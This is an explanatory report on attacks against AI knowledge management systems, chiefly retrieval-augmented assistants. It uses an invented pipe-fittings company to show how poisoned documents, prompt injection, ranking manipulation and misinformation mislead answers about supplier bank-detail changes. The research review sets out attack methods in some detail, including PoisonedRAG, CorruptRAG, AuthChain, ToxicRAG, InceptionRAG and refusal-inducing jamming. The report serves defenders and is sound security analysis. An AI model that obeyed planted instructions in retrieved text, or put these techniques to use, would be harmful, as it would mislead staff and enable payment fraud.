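# Adversarial attacks, misinformation and manipulated rankings in AI-based knowledge management systems

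## How organisations use machine learning to manage knowledge

A knowledge management system is the software an organisation uses to capture, store, find and share what its people know. It usually consists of several tools. *Transforming Knowledge Management Using Generative AI* (Kudryavtsev, Khan and Kauttonen, 2024) lists document management systems, databases, note-taking tools, internal repositories, file-sharing platforms and email, and staff lose time searching through all of them. Scholars disagree about how to define knowledge management itself. *Challenges of Applying Generative AI in Knowledge Management* (Strelau, 2025) collects several definitions, some centred on people passing on what they know and others on methods and tools.

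Organisations use machine learning to manage knowledge in four main ways. Semantic search finds text by its meaning, so a query for "vendor account change" also finds a page titled "New bank details for suppliers". A language model can then write an answer from the documents found. Recommender systems suggest documents, colleagues or products that users did not ask for by name. Predictive models use database records to estimate, for example, which invoices are fraudulent. Six Finnish companies examined their needs in detail with Kudryavtsev and colleagues, and for accessing knowledge they most wanted a tool like ChatGPT for their own documents and data. Large firms have already built such assistants, including the consultancy McKinsey, whose internal platform is called Lilli.

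Employees who searched the old intranet saw a list of files and could judge each one by its author, date and appearance. Now they often see a single paragraph that a model wrote after reading the files, so anyone who can add or change files can influence what it says. A fraudster may do this deliberately, a seller may pad a product page to raise its ranking, and a colleague may do it unknowingly by leaving last year's price list in a shared folder.

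### How many organisations do this

Official surveys mostly count AI of any kind, and they show its use rising fast. Germany's federal statistics office, Destatis, reports in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that 37% of firms with at least ten staff use AI, up from 26% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 250 staff, the share is 73%. Of the firms that use AI, 54% use it to analyse written language, which works out at about a fifth of all German firms with at least ten staff. In the EU, 11.8% of firms used AI to analyse written language in 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). This was the most common use of AI, up 4.9 percentage points in a year.

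American figures are lower, partly because the Census Bureau also surveys the smallest firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Where workers used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing and editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). By early October 2026, the share of all US firms using AI had reached 24.6%, according to Census data charted in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied.

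Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey question. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and then widened this to any business function. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) plotted both series in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, which shows that about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes under the old wording in September 2025, and about 30% under the new one by February 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Of these, 69% said their firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

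The official categories closest to a system that answers from a firm's own documents are text analysis and information search, but both also cover other uses, such as a clerk asking a public chatbot for help with a spreadsheet. A McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents comes closer to measuring such systems. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise. The survey also covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, knowledge management ranked second among business functions for agents at scale, at 11%, behind IT at 12%. McKinsey's respondents lean towards large companies, so these shares are probably higher than those for business as a whole.

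### One question, from document to answer

Brackwell Fittings, an invented company, makes pipe fittings and has 600 staff and about 900 suppliers. A new buyer asks the company's AI assistant how to change a supplier's bank details. The correct answer is in section 7 of the purchasing manual. Staff must phone the supplier on the number already in the supplier record, never on a number in the request, and a second person in finance must approve the change before the next payment goes out. The rule exists because criminals pose as suppliers to redirect payments, so a wrong answer could send a month of invoice payments to a thief.

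The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to the question from a knowledge base (the documents and records the system searches) and a language model answers from those passages. The company could instead train a model on its manuals, but the model would need more training each time a manual changed, and its answers could not easily be traced to a source. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the RAG process into six stages, from the outside sources to the final response. They stress that an attacker can steer the result without touching the model or the user's question. It therefore matters a great deal who can add or change material at each stage.

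In the first step, ingestion, software collects the documents and converts them to plain text, using character recognition for scans. Brackwell has connected its purchasing manual, a shared drive, the archive of customer support tickets, the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, and a few outside web pages on payment rules. Employees and contractors can write to the drive, and a transcription program adds meeting notes to it every afternoon. Customers write the tickets, suppliers write the emails and attachments, and strangers write the web pages. Connecting the mailbox let suppliers write to the knowledge base, though nobody at Brackwell had decided to allow this.

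The software then splits each document into passages, the units that it stores and retrieves. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes a pipeline for regulatory documents that uses passages of 500 to 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), very roughly 400 to 600 English words. Passages from spreadsheets and PDFs may be much smaller. In *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026), each is a single row or paragraph, stored with a note of the document and section it came from. Without such a note, a paragraph retrieved from page six would not show that page one marks the document "Superseded". Splitting doesn't let anyone new add text, but the notes often come from the file's title and date fields, which the file's author filled in.

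Next, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model's developers trained it on texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the lists in an index, which administrators and any program with the right password can write to. Whoever supplies or retrains the embedding model controls which texts get similar lists.

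When the buyer's question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the retriever compares the question with every passage, or in a large index with a well-chosen part of them. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question and $p$ is the embedding of the passage. A cosine of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The question has the embedding $q = (2, 1, 2)$, whose length is $\sqrt{4+1+4} = 3$. The passage on the current procedure has the embedding $p = (2, 2, 1)$, also of length 3. The products of the matching numbers add up to $4 + 2 + 2 = 8$,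 and the product of the lengths is $3 \times 3 = 9$, so the cosine is $8/9$, or about 0.89.

| Passage in Brackwell's knowledge base | Embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for bank details, 2021 version | (6, 2, 3) | 0.95 |
| Procedure for bank details, current version | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 |
| Supplier's email announcing a new account | (0, 3, 4) | 0.73 |
| Holiday policy | (−2, 2, 1) | 0.00 |

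The retriever returns the top $k$ passages. With $k = 3$, it returns every passage except the holiday policy. The outdated procedure ranks first because its wording is closer to the question. The formula does not account for truth, date or authorship, so a copy of the current procedure with one digit of a phone number changed would score almost the same as the original.

Many systems combine cosine similarity with an older search method that matches exact words, which helps with form numbers and supplier names. *Advancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Structured Enterprise and Internal Data* (2025) describes a system, tested on company policy documents, that weights cosine similarity at 0.6 and word matching at 0.4. Everyone who writes to the knowledge base competes for the $k$ places in the search results under either measure.

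After retrieval, a second model called a reranker often reads the question together with each passage and scores the pair. This is more accurate than comparing their separate embeddings but slower, so the reranker sees only the candidates that the retriever found. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) calls embedding similarity "a coarse proxy for relevance", and the reranker corrects some of its mistakes. At Brackwell, it moves the current procedure to the top because that version spells out the steps, while the 2021 version drops to second place but stays in the results. The reranker scores the passage's own text, so the passage's author can influence this score too. If Brackwell replaced the manual paragraphs with supplier descriptions, the same system would recommend whom to ask for a quote on valves, and every supplier would have a reason to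 care about how its description was worded.

The software then assembles the prompt, the full text that goes to the language model. It contains standing instructions from Brackwell's IT department or its vendor, then the passages, then the buyer's question. The regulatory pipeline typically puts 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of passages into the prompt, so the buyer's eight words are a tiny part of it. Text from the IT department, a supplier and the buyer reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Labels and markers can show which part is which, but the model has to learn to follow them.

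Finally, the model writes an answer telling the buyer to phone the supplier on the number in the supplier record and then get a second approval, citing section 7 of the manual. The buyer can click the citation and check, which is the main advantage of RAG over a model answering from memory, but people may not always do so. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a Gallup study (Kemp, 2026), found that frequent users of AI say they spend less time searching than before, and they presumably used to spend some of that time looking at the documents themselves. If Brackwell saves chat transcripts to the shared drive, the next ingestion run picks them up, and the model's answers can become sources for later ones.

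The first version of that regulatory pipeline always fetched the same passages for the same question, which made faults easy to trace but meant the system could not recover when a search failed. In newer "agentic" designs, the language model picks the search terms, reads the results and searches again. This makes the system more capable but harder to audit, because text the model reads in one search can change what it looks for in the next. An agent with the right permissions could also fill in the bank-details form itself.

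Xu and colleagues sorted 64 papers on attacks by where the attacker first intervenes. In 42 of them, the attacker starts before retrieval, by planting or altering content. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study up to April 2026, and real attackers may choose differently. Still, the knowledge base is the part of the system that most people can write to.

### Scores and forecasts from records

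Models in the second branch of machine learning in knowledge management use a row of a business database, rather than documents or a prompt, to predict a number such as a risk, a price or next month's demand. In 2025, 10.8% of all firms in Ireland used data mining, making it the most common AI technology there, ahead of text generation at 9.3%, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a release from the Central Statistics Office (CSO). In Germany, Destatis found that 28% of the firms that use AI use it in accounting, controlling or financial administration.

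Brackwell also has a model of this kind, which scores each incoming invoice for fraud. It is built from three years of past invoices, each stored as a row and labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Suppliers provided most of the values in those rows, clerks typed some of them, and the purchasing software filled in the rest. The finance team wrote the labels, and it labelled any fraud that nobody had discovered as genuine.

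Training then finds the weights that best separate the two kinds of row. Many companies use large sets of decision trees for such tables, and a newer sort of model, the tabular foundation model, skips this step and reads the labelled examples at the moment of prediction. A logistic regression is simpler and shows the arithmetic. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds everything up to a sum $z$, and turns the sum into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose an invoice arrives for three times the supplier's usual amount, payable to a new account abroad:

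| What the model reads | Value | Weight | Adds to $z$ | Who sets the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting point | – | – | −4.0 | Training |
| Bank details changed in the last 30 days | 1 (yes) | 1.5 | +1.5 | Supplier asks, clerk enters |
| Bank and supplier in different countries | 1 (yes) | 2.0 | +2.0 | Supplier |
| Amount, as a multiple of the usual invoice | 3 | 0.5 | +1.5 | Supplier |

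The sum is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. Brackwell holds any invoice with a probability above 0.5, so a person reviews this one. An ordinary invoice, with no recent change, a domestic bank and the usual amount, has a sum of −3.5 and a probability of 0.03, and the software pays it without review. The supplier influences every line of the table except the first.

Forecasts work in much the same way. A model predicts next month's demand for a valve from past orders. Customers can change that data by placing and cancelling orders, as can the warehouse staff who count stock and any other software that feeds the table. Unlike a RAG answer, a score comes with no passage to open, so an employee who doubts a score of 0.03 has to go back to the input row and check where each value came from.

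### Two measures

Experiments on both branches mainly use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker chose. If researchers plant a document in a copy of Brackwell's knowledge base, ask about bank details in 100 different wordings, and get the planted phone number 60 times, the rate is 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest items that a detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 2%, a detector would flag 400 of 20,000 honest passages, which someone would then have to review.

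Attack success rates and false-positive rates both need care when compared across studies. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking studies by attack success rate, because one study may give attackers the exact question in advance and let them plant five passages, while another allows neither. A false-positive rate likewise depends on which legitimate documents the researchers tested. Brackwell's supplier emails, full of account numbers and urgent requests, would probably set off a detector more often than its holiday policy.

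## Attack, manipulation, misinformation and error: how they differ

Suppose Brackwell's assistant tells the new buyer to confirm a supplier's bank details by phoning the number printed in the request. A thief may have planted that advice, a colleague may have written it by mistake, or the model may have misread a correct passage. The buyer sees the same answer in each case, but whoever has to fix the problem needs to know the cause. The terminology is also inconsistent. The US standards agency uses "poisoning" for tampering with a model's training, while most RAG researchers use it for planting documents in a knowledge base.

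### Three tests for five threats

Most cases can be told apart by what someone changed, when the change takes effect, and whether anyone intended the result. Intention and timing are established ways to sort AI risks. *Emerging threats in AI* (Seghid, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT repository that sorts 1,612 risks by intention, timing and the entity that caused them. Asking what changed is more practical because it shows an investigator where to look.

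| Threat | What changes | When it takes effect | Does anyone intend the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | The question, or the record that a model scores | Immediately, for that input only | Yes |
| Poisoned document | The stored content | Each time the retriever picks it | Yes |
| Prompt injection | The instructions that the model follows | When the model reads the text | Usually |
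| Ranking manipulation | The order of results | Each time a search finds the item | Yes |
| Misinformation | Often nothing: the content was wrong from the start, or went out of date | Each time the retriever picks it | Not necessarily |

An attacker has to carefully prepare a new adversarial input for every attempt. If the suspicious invoice in the earlier example had been for the supplier's usual amount, the sum would have fallen from 1.0 to 0 and the probability to 0.5, just low enough for Brackwell's software to pay the invoice without review. A poisoned document, by contrast, stays in the knowledge base until someone removes it, and it can mislead people the attacker has never heard of.

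Text counts as a prompt injection if the model treats it as an instruction, whatever its author intended. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the non-profit OWASP foundation's list of security risks, includes an unintentional case. A company puts an instruction in a job description to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant who doesn't know this uses a language model to improve a résumé and triggers the detection. The company planted the instruction deliberately but the applicant triggered it by accident, so whether the injection was intentional depends on whose intent one considers.

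The categories overlap. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can use a planted document as false evidence, as text that surfaces only when a question contains a trigger phrase, or as a carrier for instructions. The document is poisoned in all three cases, and it is also a prompt injection if it carries instructions.

Misinformation is false or outdated content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. OWASP instead applies the word to a model's output. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 definition covers wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that is believable enough to sway a person's decision or an automated process. By that definition, a model that invents a believable policy has produced misinformation even if every document in the knowledge base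 is correct.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model states an attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Xu and colleagues describe the goal in terms of integrity, availability and confidentiality, the three classic concerns of computer security. In a RAG system, breaching these means a wrong answer, no answer and a leak, respectively. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* (2026) chooses a set of questions and the wrong answer that the system should give to each. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes an attacker who plants one document to cause a "soft failure", in which the system doesn't openly refuse but gives the user no useful answer. At Brackwell, a buyer who got no useful answer might rely on the nearest guidance available, which could be the thief's own email.

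Leaks seem to need the least access. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) assumes that an attacker seeking private content only has to ask questions, while one trying to corrupt the answers needs write access to the database. Planted text can also cause leaks. In *RAG security*, the security consultant Schneider (2026) describes a 2024 flaw in the workplace chat assistant Slack AI. Anyone with an account in a workspace could post instructions in a public channel, and these might lead the assistant to create a link that leaked another user's data.

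Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box (full knowledge of the system), black-box (little or none) or something in between. A white-box attacker can calculate which word changes will raise a document's similarity to a question. "Black-box" covers quite different attackers:

- In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), the attacker knows the target question but nothing about the retriever or the language model.
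- In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the attacker can also put questions to the system and read its answers, which allows trial and error.
- In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker doesn't know what the knowledge base contains, and aims at a particular fact without knowing how users will ask about it.

An attacker's knowledge of the documents matters, as well as their knowledge of the model. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) separates the two and uses the term "aware observer" for someone who knows some or all of the data but cannot inspect the model. Most Brackwell employees would be aware observers. They know how the purchasing manual is worded and what new buyers tend to ask, which may be more useful to a fraudster than knowing the model's parameters.

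Only someone with write access can plant text, and adding a document is a much weaker power than editing one. In *ToxicRAG*, *MIRAGE* and *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the attacker adds a single document for each target and leaves the honest ones in place, so the planted text has to compete with them. Someone who can edit the purchasing manual can replace the honest text and avoid that competition. Retrieval software may not help distinguish people who can add documents from people who can edit them. *TriShieldRAG* notes that a search library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may write one, and leaves this to the system around it.

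The experiments generally assume that the attacker has write access, and *ToxicRAG* explicitly does not examine whether real deployments would grant it. The reported success rates therefore apply only to attackers who have already inserted a document. At Brackwell, the difficulty of inserting one depends on the mailbox, the ticket archive and the permissions on the shared drive.

### How this fits NIST's taxonomy

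*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, it lists the same three attacker goals as traditional security taxonomies, but uses the term "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". For generative models, it adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round restrictions that the system's owner has imposed.

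An attacker's ability to add or alter data has several names. Control over the documents or web pages that a generative system reads while running is "resource control". For predictive models, altering an invoice that a model is about to score requires "testing data control" and is an evasion attack, while adding false invoices to the training records requires "training data control" and is data poisoning. This distinction is less clear for tabular foundation models, because tampering with their labelled examples resembles data poisoning even though the organisation has not trained anything on those examples.

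Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term "poisoning attacks" for the training stage. They classify planting a document in a RAG system as "knowledge base poisoning", a technique of indirect prompt injection, meaning prompt injection through material that the system fetches. This grouping makes sense by capability, since both attacks need resource control, but it is less helpful for choosing a defence. A planted memo that only gives the wrong rule for bank details contains no instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would let it through.

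The taxonomy deliberately excludes failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. Its index of attacks has no entry for ranking manipulation. These choices are reasonable for a guide to attacks on machine learning, but a knowledge manager who used the taxonomy as a checklist would miss several causes of wrong answers.

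### Hard cases

A finance employee writes, mistakenly but in good faith, that buyers may confirm new bank details by email. She wants the assistant to repeat this, but she does not intend the answer to be wrong. The intent test has to apply to the falsehood, not to the act of writing, so her page is misinformation. If a thief had uploaded the same page, it would be a poisoned document, and software that reads only the text could not distinguish the two.

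The 2021 procedure in Brackwell's knowledge base was correct when it was written, but nobody has updated it, and it became misinformation the day the company changed its rule. A provenance record would show a genuine author and date, so only an expiry date or a link to the new version would reveal the problem. The same file could also become part of an attack. If the old rule was laxer, a dishonest employee might upload a fresh copy to keep it in circulation, and that copy would be a poisoned document.

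Suppose a valve supplier words its brochure so that AI search will favour it, and every statement in it is true. This is legitimate if the brochure ranks well because it answers buyers' questions. It becomes ranking manipulation if the brochure ranks higher than it merits, which is a matter of judgement. One rough sign is whether the new wording helps human readers. Adding a pressure rating that buyers often ask for would help them, unlike repeating twenty likely questions in tiny print. If the brochure also included a line telling the model to recommend this supplier first, it would be a prompt injection too.

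Accurate documents can also push other documents out of the search results. In the earlier search example, the current procedure ranked second of the three retrieved passages, with a cosine of 0.89. Someone could plant two accurate memos about payment dates, worded so closely to the buyer's question that they score 0.92 and 0.91. The current procedure would then drop to fourth place, so it would not be retrieved or passed to the reranker. The memos contain no misinformation, so checking them for false statements would not expose them. They are still poisoned documents, because someone planted them to change the answer, and they work by manipulating the ranking.

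A criminal who steals a purchasing manager's password could do more with less text by changing "the number in the supplier record" to "the number in the request" in section 7 of the manual. The stolen password is an ordinary IT security problem, but the edit creates a very effective poisoned document. The edit replaces the correct passage instead of competing with it, barely changes the similarity score, and appears in the change log under an authorised author's name. The assistant starts giving the new advice after the next ingestion run.

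### When intent matters

The buyer who follows bad advice loses the money to the thief whether a criminal or a careless colleague wrote it. Precautions that don't depend on the cause are therefore useful, such as a second approval in finance, which can stop the payment in either case. An automatic check on documents usually has to work without knowing the intent too, because it has only the text and perhaps a record of who changed it.

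Once an investigation begins, the right response depends largely on intent. If the error was an honest mistake, Brackwell should correct the page and perhaps add a review step. Punishing the author would mainly discourage colleagues from writing things down. If the change was deliberate, Brackwell should distrust everything else written by the same person or account, withdraw access, preserve the logs and check recent payments. The brochure falls somewhere in between, and Brackwell would probably complain to the supplier or change how it ranks brochures.

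Intent also affects what is likely to happen next. Honest mistakes are scattered across many subjects, and most do little harm. A thief targets the page that controls payments, and will probably try again with different wording after Brackwell deletes the first attempt. The rate of honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the damage an attacker could do.

### Attacks and defences in the research literature

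The 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues sorted are part of a set of 135 studies of RAG security that first appeared between May 2020 and April 2026. Of the rest, 56 mainly propose defences and 15 mainly evaluate systems. The survey sorts the defences by where they mainly intervene.

| Point in the process | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval, in the stored content | 42 | 4 |
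| During retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| After retrieval, when the model reads the passages | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of private content | 16 | 19 |

The first row makes the gap between attacks and defences look larger than it is. A document with hidden instructions counts among the 42 attacks because the attacker must first plant it, although it does its damage when the model reads it. Many of the 21 defences that work after retrieval are meant for these documents, so having only four early defences does not leave all of the other 38 attacks unopposed. Early checks still have an advantage, because a planted passage has to be caught only once at entry, while a later defence has to work every time the retriever picks it. Later defences also tend to look for passages that seem out of place, and Xu and colleagues warn that newer attacks produce fluent text that blends in. Only two of the four early defences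 record where content came from, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passage responsible after the answer has gone out.

Practice may be lopsided in the same way. Schneider describes security teams that spend hours checking what users type but accept documents without scrutiny because they count as internal data. This is one consultant's impression, but Brackwell's unplanned connection to its suppliers' mailbox fits it.

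Attacks and defences also differ in their targets. In 31 of the 64 attack studies, the attacker does not work from a fixed list of questions or records. The survey's descriptions suggest that six of these try to extract as much private content as possible and the other 25 target questions that people have yet to ask. Only 2 of the 56 defences address such open-ended targets, and both protect against leaks, so none was mainly designed to protect the answers to a whole range of future questions.

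No company can list in advance everything its staff will ask, so a defence that protects 100 known questions may work less well on the next 100. Some attacks would also be invisible in any single answer. Suppose planted documents raised the share of answers recommending one valve supplier from 20% to 30%. Each recommendation might look sensible, and Brackwell would notice the shift only by comparing many answers over time.

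These counts do not measure risk, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the extent to which an event threatens something, together with the severity of the outcome. Some of the gap between 42 and 4 probably exists because researchers can plant a document in a copy of a public dataset without anyone's permission, but need a real organisation to test who may approve a manual. Companies also have file permissions and approval procedures that never appear in a paper about RAG. The counts also depend on how the papers were selected. A language model did the screening and found 552 eligible works, experts chose 132 of them, and three more came from following up references. Xu and colleagues say that their figures show broad patterns and are not exact measurements of the field.

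Incident counts have the opposite problem, because they include only what someone noticed and reported. For its 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, OWASP (2026) weighed its experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents for the first time. Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on raw incident numbers. OWASP attributes this to companies fighting it hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but prompt injection could also be less common than experts fear. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh place and is among the leading threats by number of incidents. OWASP defines it by output, so its incident count combines answers based on false documents with answers the model made up.

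A better measure is the share of documents in a real sample that contain an attack. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that about 1% of real résumés contained hidden instructions, and that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This shows how often applicants try the attack, but not how often it gets them an interview.

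## Poisoned documents

The simplest way to mislead a RAG system is to plant a document that states a wrong answer as fact and contains no instructions to the model.

### Two conditions

A poisoned document has to get into the top $k$ passages for the question, and the model then has to prefer its claim to whatever the other passages say. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They derive both from a formula for what the attacker wants:

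$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big)$$

The attacker picks $M$ questions, $Q_1$ to $Q_M$, and a false answer $R_i$ for each, then adds a set of planted passages $\Gamma$ to the honest knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$. The retriever picks $k$ passages, $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$, from the combined set. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum divided by $M$ is the attack success rate. The attacker chooses $\Gamma$ to make this rate as high as possible.

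The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only copies the question will rank very high but gives the model no answer, while a persuasive false paragraph may be too unlike the question to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a public set of real Google searches, with 2.68 million Wikipedia passages as the knowledge base. They planted five passages per question and had the retriever return five. Passages that only repeated the question filled all five places but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. Passages that only made the false claim took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Passages that did both succeeded 97% of the time.

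Access to the embedding model's parameters helped the attacker very little. With them, the attacker could adjust the wording to be more similar to the question, but success on Natural Questions stayed at 97%. No text is more similar to a question than the question itself, so an attacker who can guess the question hardly needs the parameters.

### Five planted passages

Suppose a thief wants Brackwell's assistant to tell buyers to confirm new bank details by calling the number printed in the request. Following PoisonedRAG, the thief would have a language model write a passage of about 30 words that describes this as company practice, then check that a model shown only this passage repeats the false rule. Zou and colleagues averaged about two attempts per passage. The thief would then put the question a buyer is likely to ask in front of the passage and produce five versions with different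 wording. At Brackwell, the thief might be able to plant them by sending five emails to the invoice mailbox.

In the earlier search example, the retriever returned three passages, the best of which had a cosine of 0.95. If the five planted passages each scored 0.97, they would take all three places. The model would then read only passages that agree with each other.

In experiments with Google's PaLM 2, this attack produced the chosen answer for 97% of 100 target questions on Natural Questions. The success rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set of Bing searches over 8.8 million web passages. Success rates on seven other models of the time, including GPT-4, ranged from 88% to 98%. The size of the knowledge base made little difference, and the attack still succeeded on 95% of the same Natural Questions targets with 21 million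 Wikipedia passages. More elaborate designs reduced the success rate somewhat, to 77% on Self-RAG, which uses a model trained to judge its own sources, and to 72% on an agent that chose its own searches.

The attack also has almost no effect on questions it doesn't target. When Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions, planted passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. Brackwell's IT department could test its assistant on holiday policy, expenses and pipe sizes and find nothing wrong.

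The headline success rate of about 90% depends on a setting that favors the attacker, with five planted passages competing for five places, leaving almost no room for honest ones. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such tests show whether a model follows a context full of attacker text, rather than whether it can weigh conflicting evidence, which is more useful to know. The attack succeeds less often when honest passages are also retrieved. When the retriever returned 50 passages instead of five, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions, which is still a high rate for an attacker who wrote a tenth of the text.

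### One document instead of five

Several later attacks need only one planted document because they give the model a reason to discount the other documents.

The CorruptRAG attack, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presents the false answer as an update. The poisoned text names the true answer, calls it outdated, and gives the false answer as the latest information. One version fills in a fixed template, and another has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose so that the false claim can also affect answers to related questions. The attacker has to know the true answer, but can often get it by asking the system. According to Korn, the original experiments on Natural Questions reached success rates of 97% with the template and 95% with the rewritten version.

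A false claim that an old rule no longer applies is hard to defend against because honest updates contain the same claim. When Brackwell replaced its 2021 procedure, somebody presumably wrote a memo announcing the change, and a good assistant should believe it. An assistant that distrusted all such claims would keep recommending the 2021 procedure.

Korn measured the effect of the framing by comparing the rewritten CorruptRAG passage with a plain false one, which also represents ordinary errors such as conflicting versions of a policy. In three of the four systems he tested, most of CorruptRAG's advantage came from how the model responded to the passage after retrieval rather than from better retrieval.

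*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that relies on apparent authority. AuthChain uses a language model to break the question into what it asks for, the people or things it names, and how they are related. The planted passage covers all of these, whereas an honest passage may cover only some. AuthChain then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. At Brackwell, the planted passage might be a memo citing the auditors. With one planted passage per question and five passages retrieved, the attack succeeded 87.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions, averaged over six models. Its passages also read more naturally than PoisonedRAG's, which makes them harder to catch with a filter for odd text.

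*ToxicRAG* combines the two ideas in a short story. The planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly agree on the new one. The experiments compared it with the earlier attacks on four models, allowing each attack one document per question:

| Attack | Success on Natural Questions, range over four models | Questions for which a planted document ranked first |
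|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 90% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 85% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 74% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 65% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 47% |

The attacks that ranked first least often had the highest success rates. All the attacks reached the top five for every question, and within the top five a document's content seems to have mattered more than its position.

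The absolute rates are less reliable than the pattern. The index held 100 planted documents and at most 127 genuine passages, so nearly half of it was planted. Each figure comes from a single run, the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions, and all four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages in the index, ToxicRAG succeeded 61–63% of the time, about the same as the rewritten CorruptRAG.

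An attacker can also split a falsehood between two documents so that neither one states it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who won the 2018 World Cup. One planted passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and another says that the same team won both competitions. The model combines them and wrongly concludes that Argentina won the World Cup. With two planted passages among ten, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of Natural Questions targets with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 32.3% for PoisonedRAG under the same conditions.

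However, the logical trap accounted for only part of the attack's success. Without extra text at the end of each passage, the success rate was 42.0%. The attacker raised it by adding suffixes optimised by querying the target system, up to 25 times per question at the last stage. Some suffixes contain claims of official status or instructions about which inference to make, so the attack is partly a prompt injection. Having the model answer from each passage separately and then vote prevents it from combining the poisoned passages, but also lowers accuracy on legitimate questions that need several passages.

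### Making the system refuse

Some attackers want the system to give no answer at all, which Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call jamming. Their paper, *Machine Against the RAG*, shows that a single "blocker" document can make a RAG system refuse to answer a particular question. One of several methods they used to build blockers improves the text by trial and error and requires only the ability to query the system. It worked, but the text it produced is easy to detect. They left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions instead of different wordings of one.

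Other attacks make the system refuse any question that contains a chosen trigger word or phrase. A valve supplier could try to make Brackwell's assistant decline every question that names a competitor. BadRAG, one of these attacks, plants text that sets off the model's safety training, so the refusal looks like ordinary caution.

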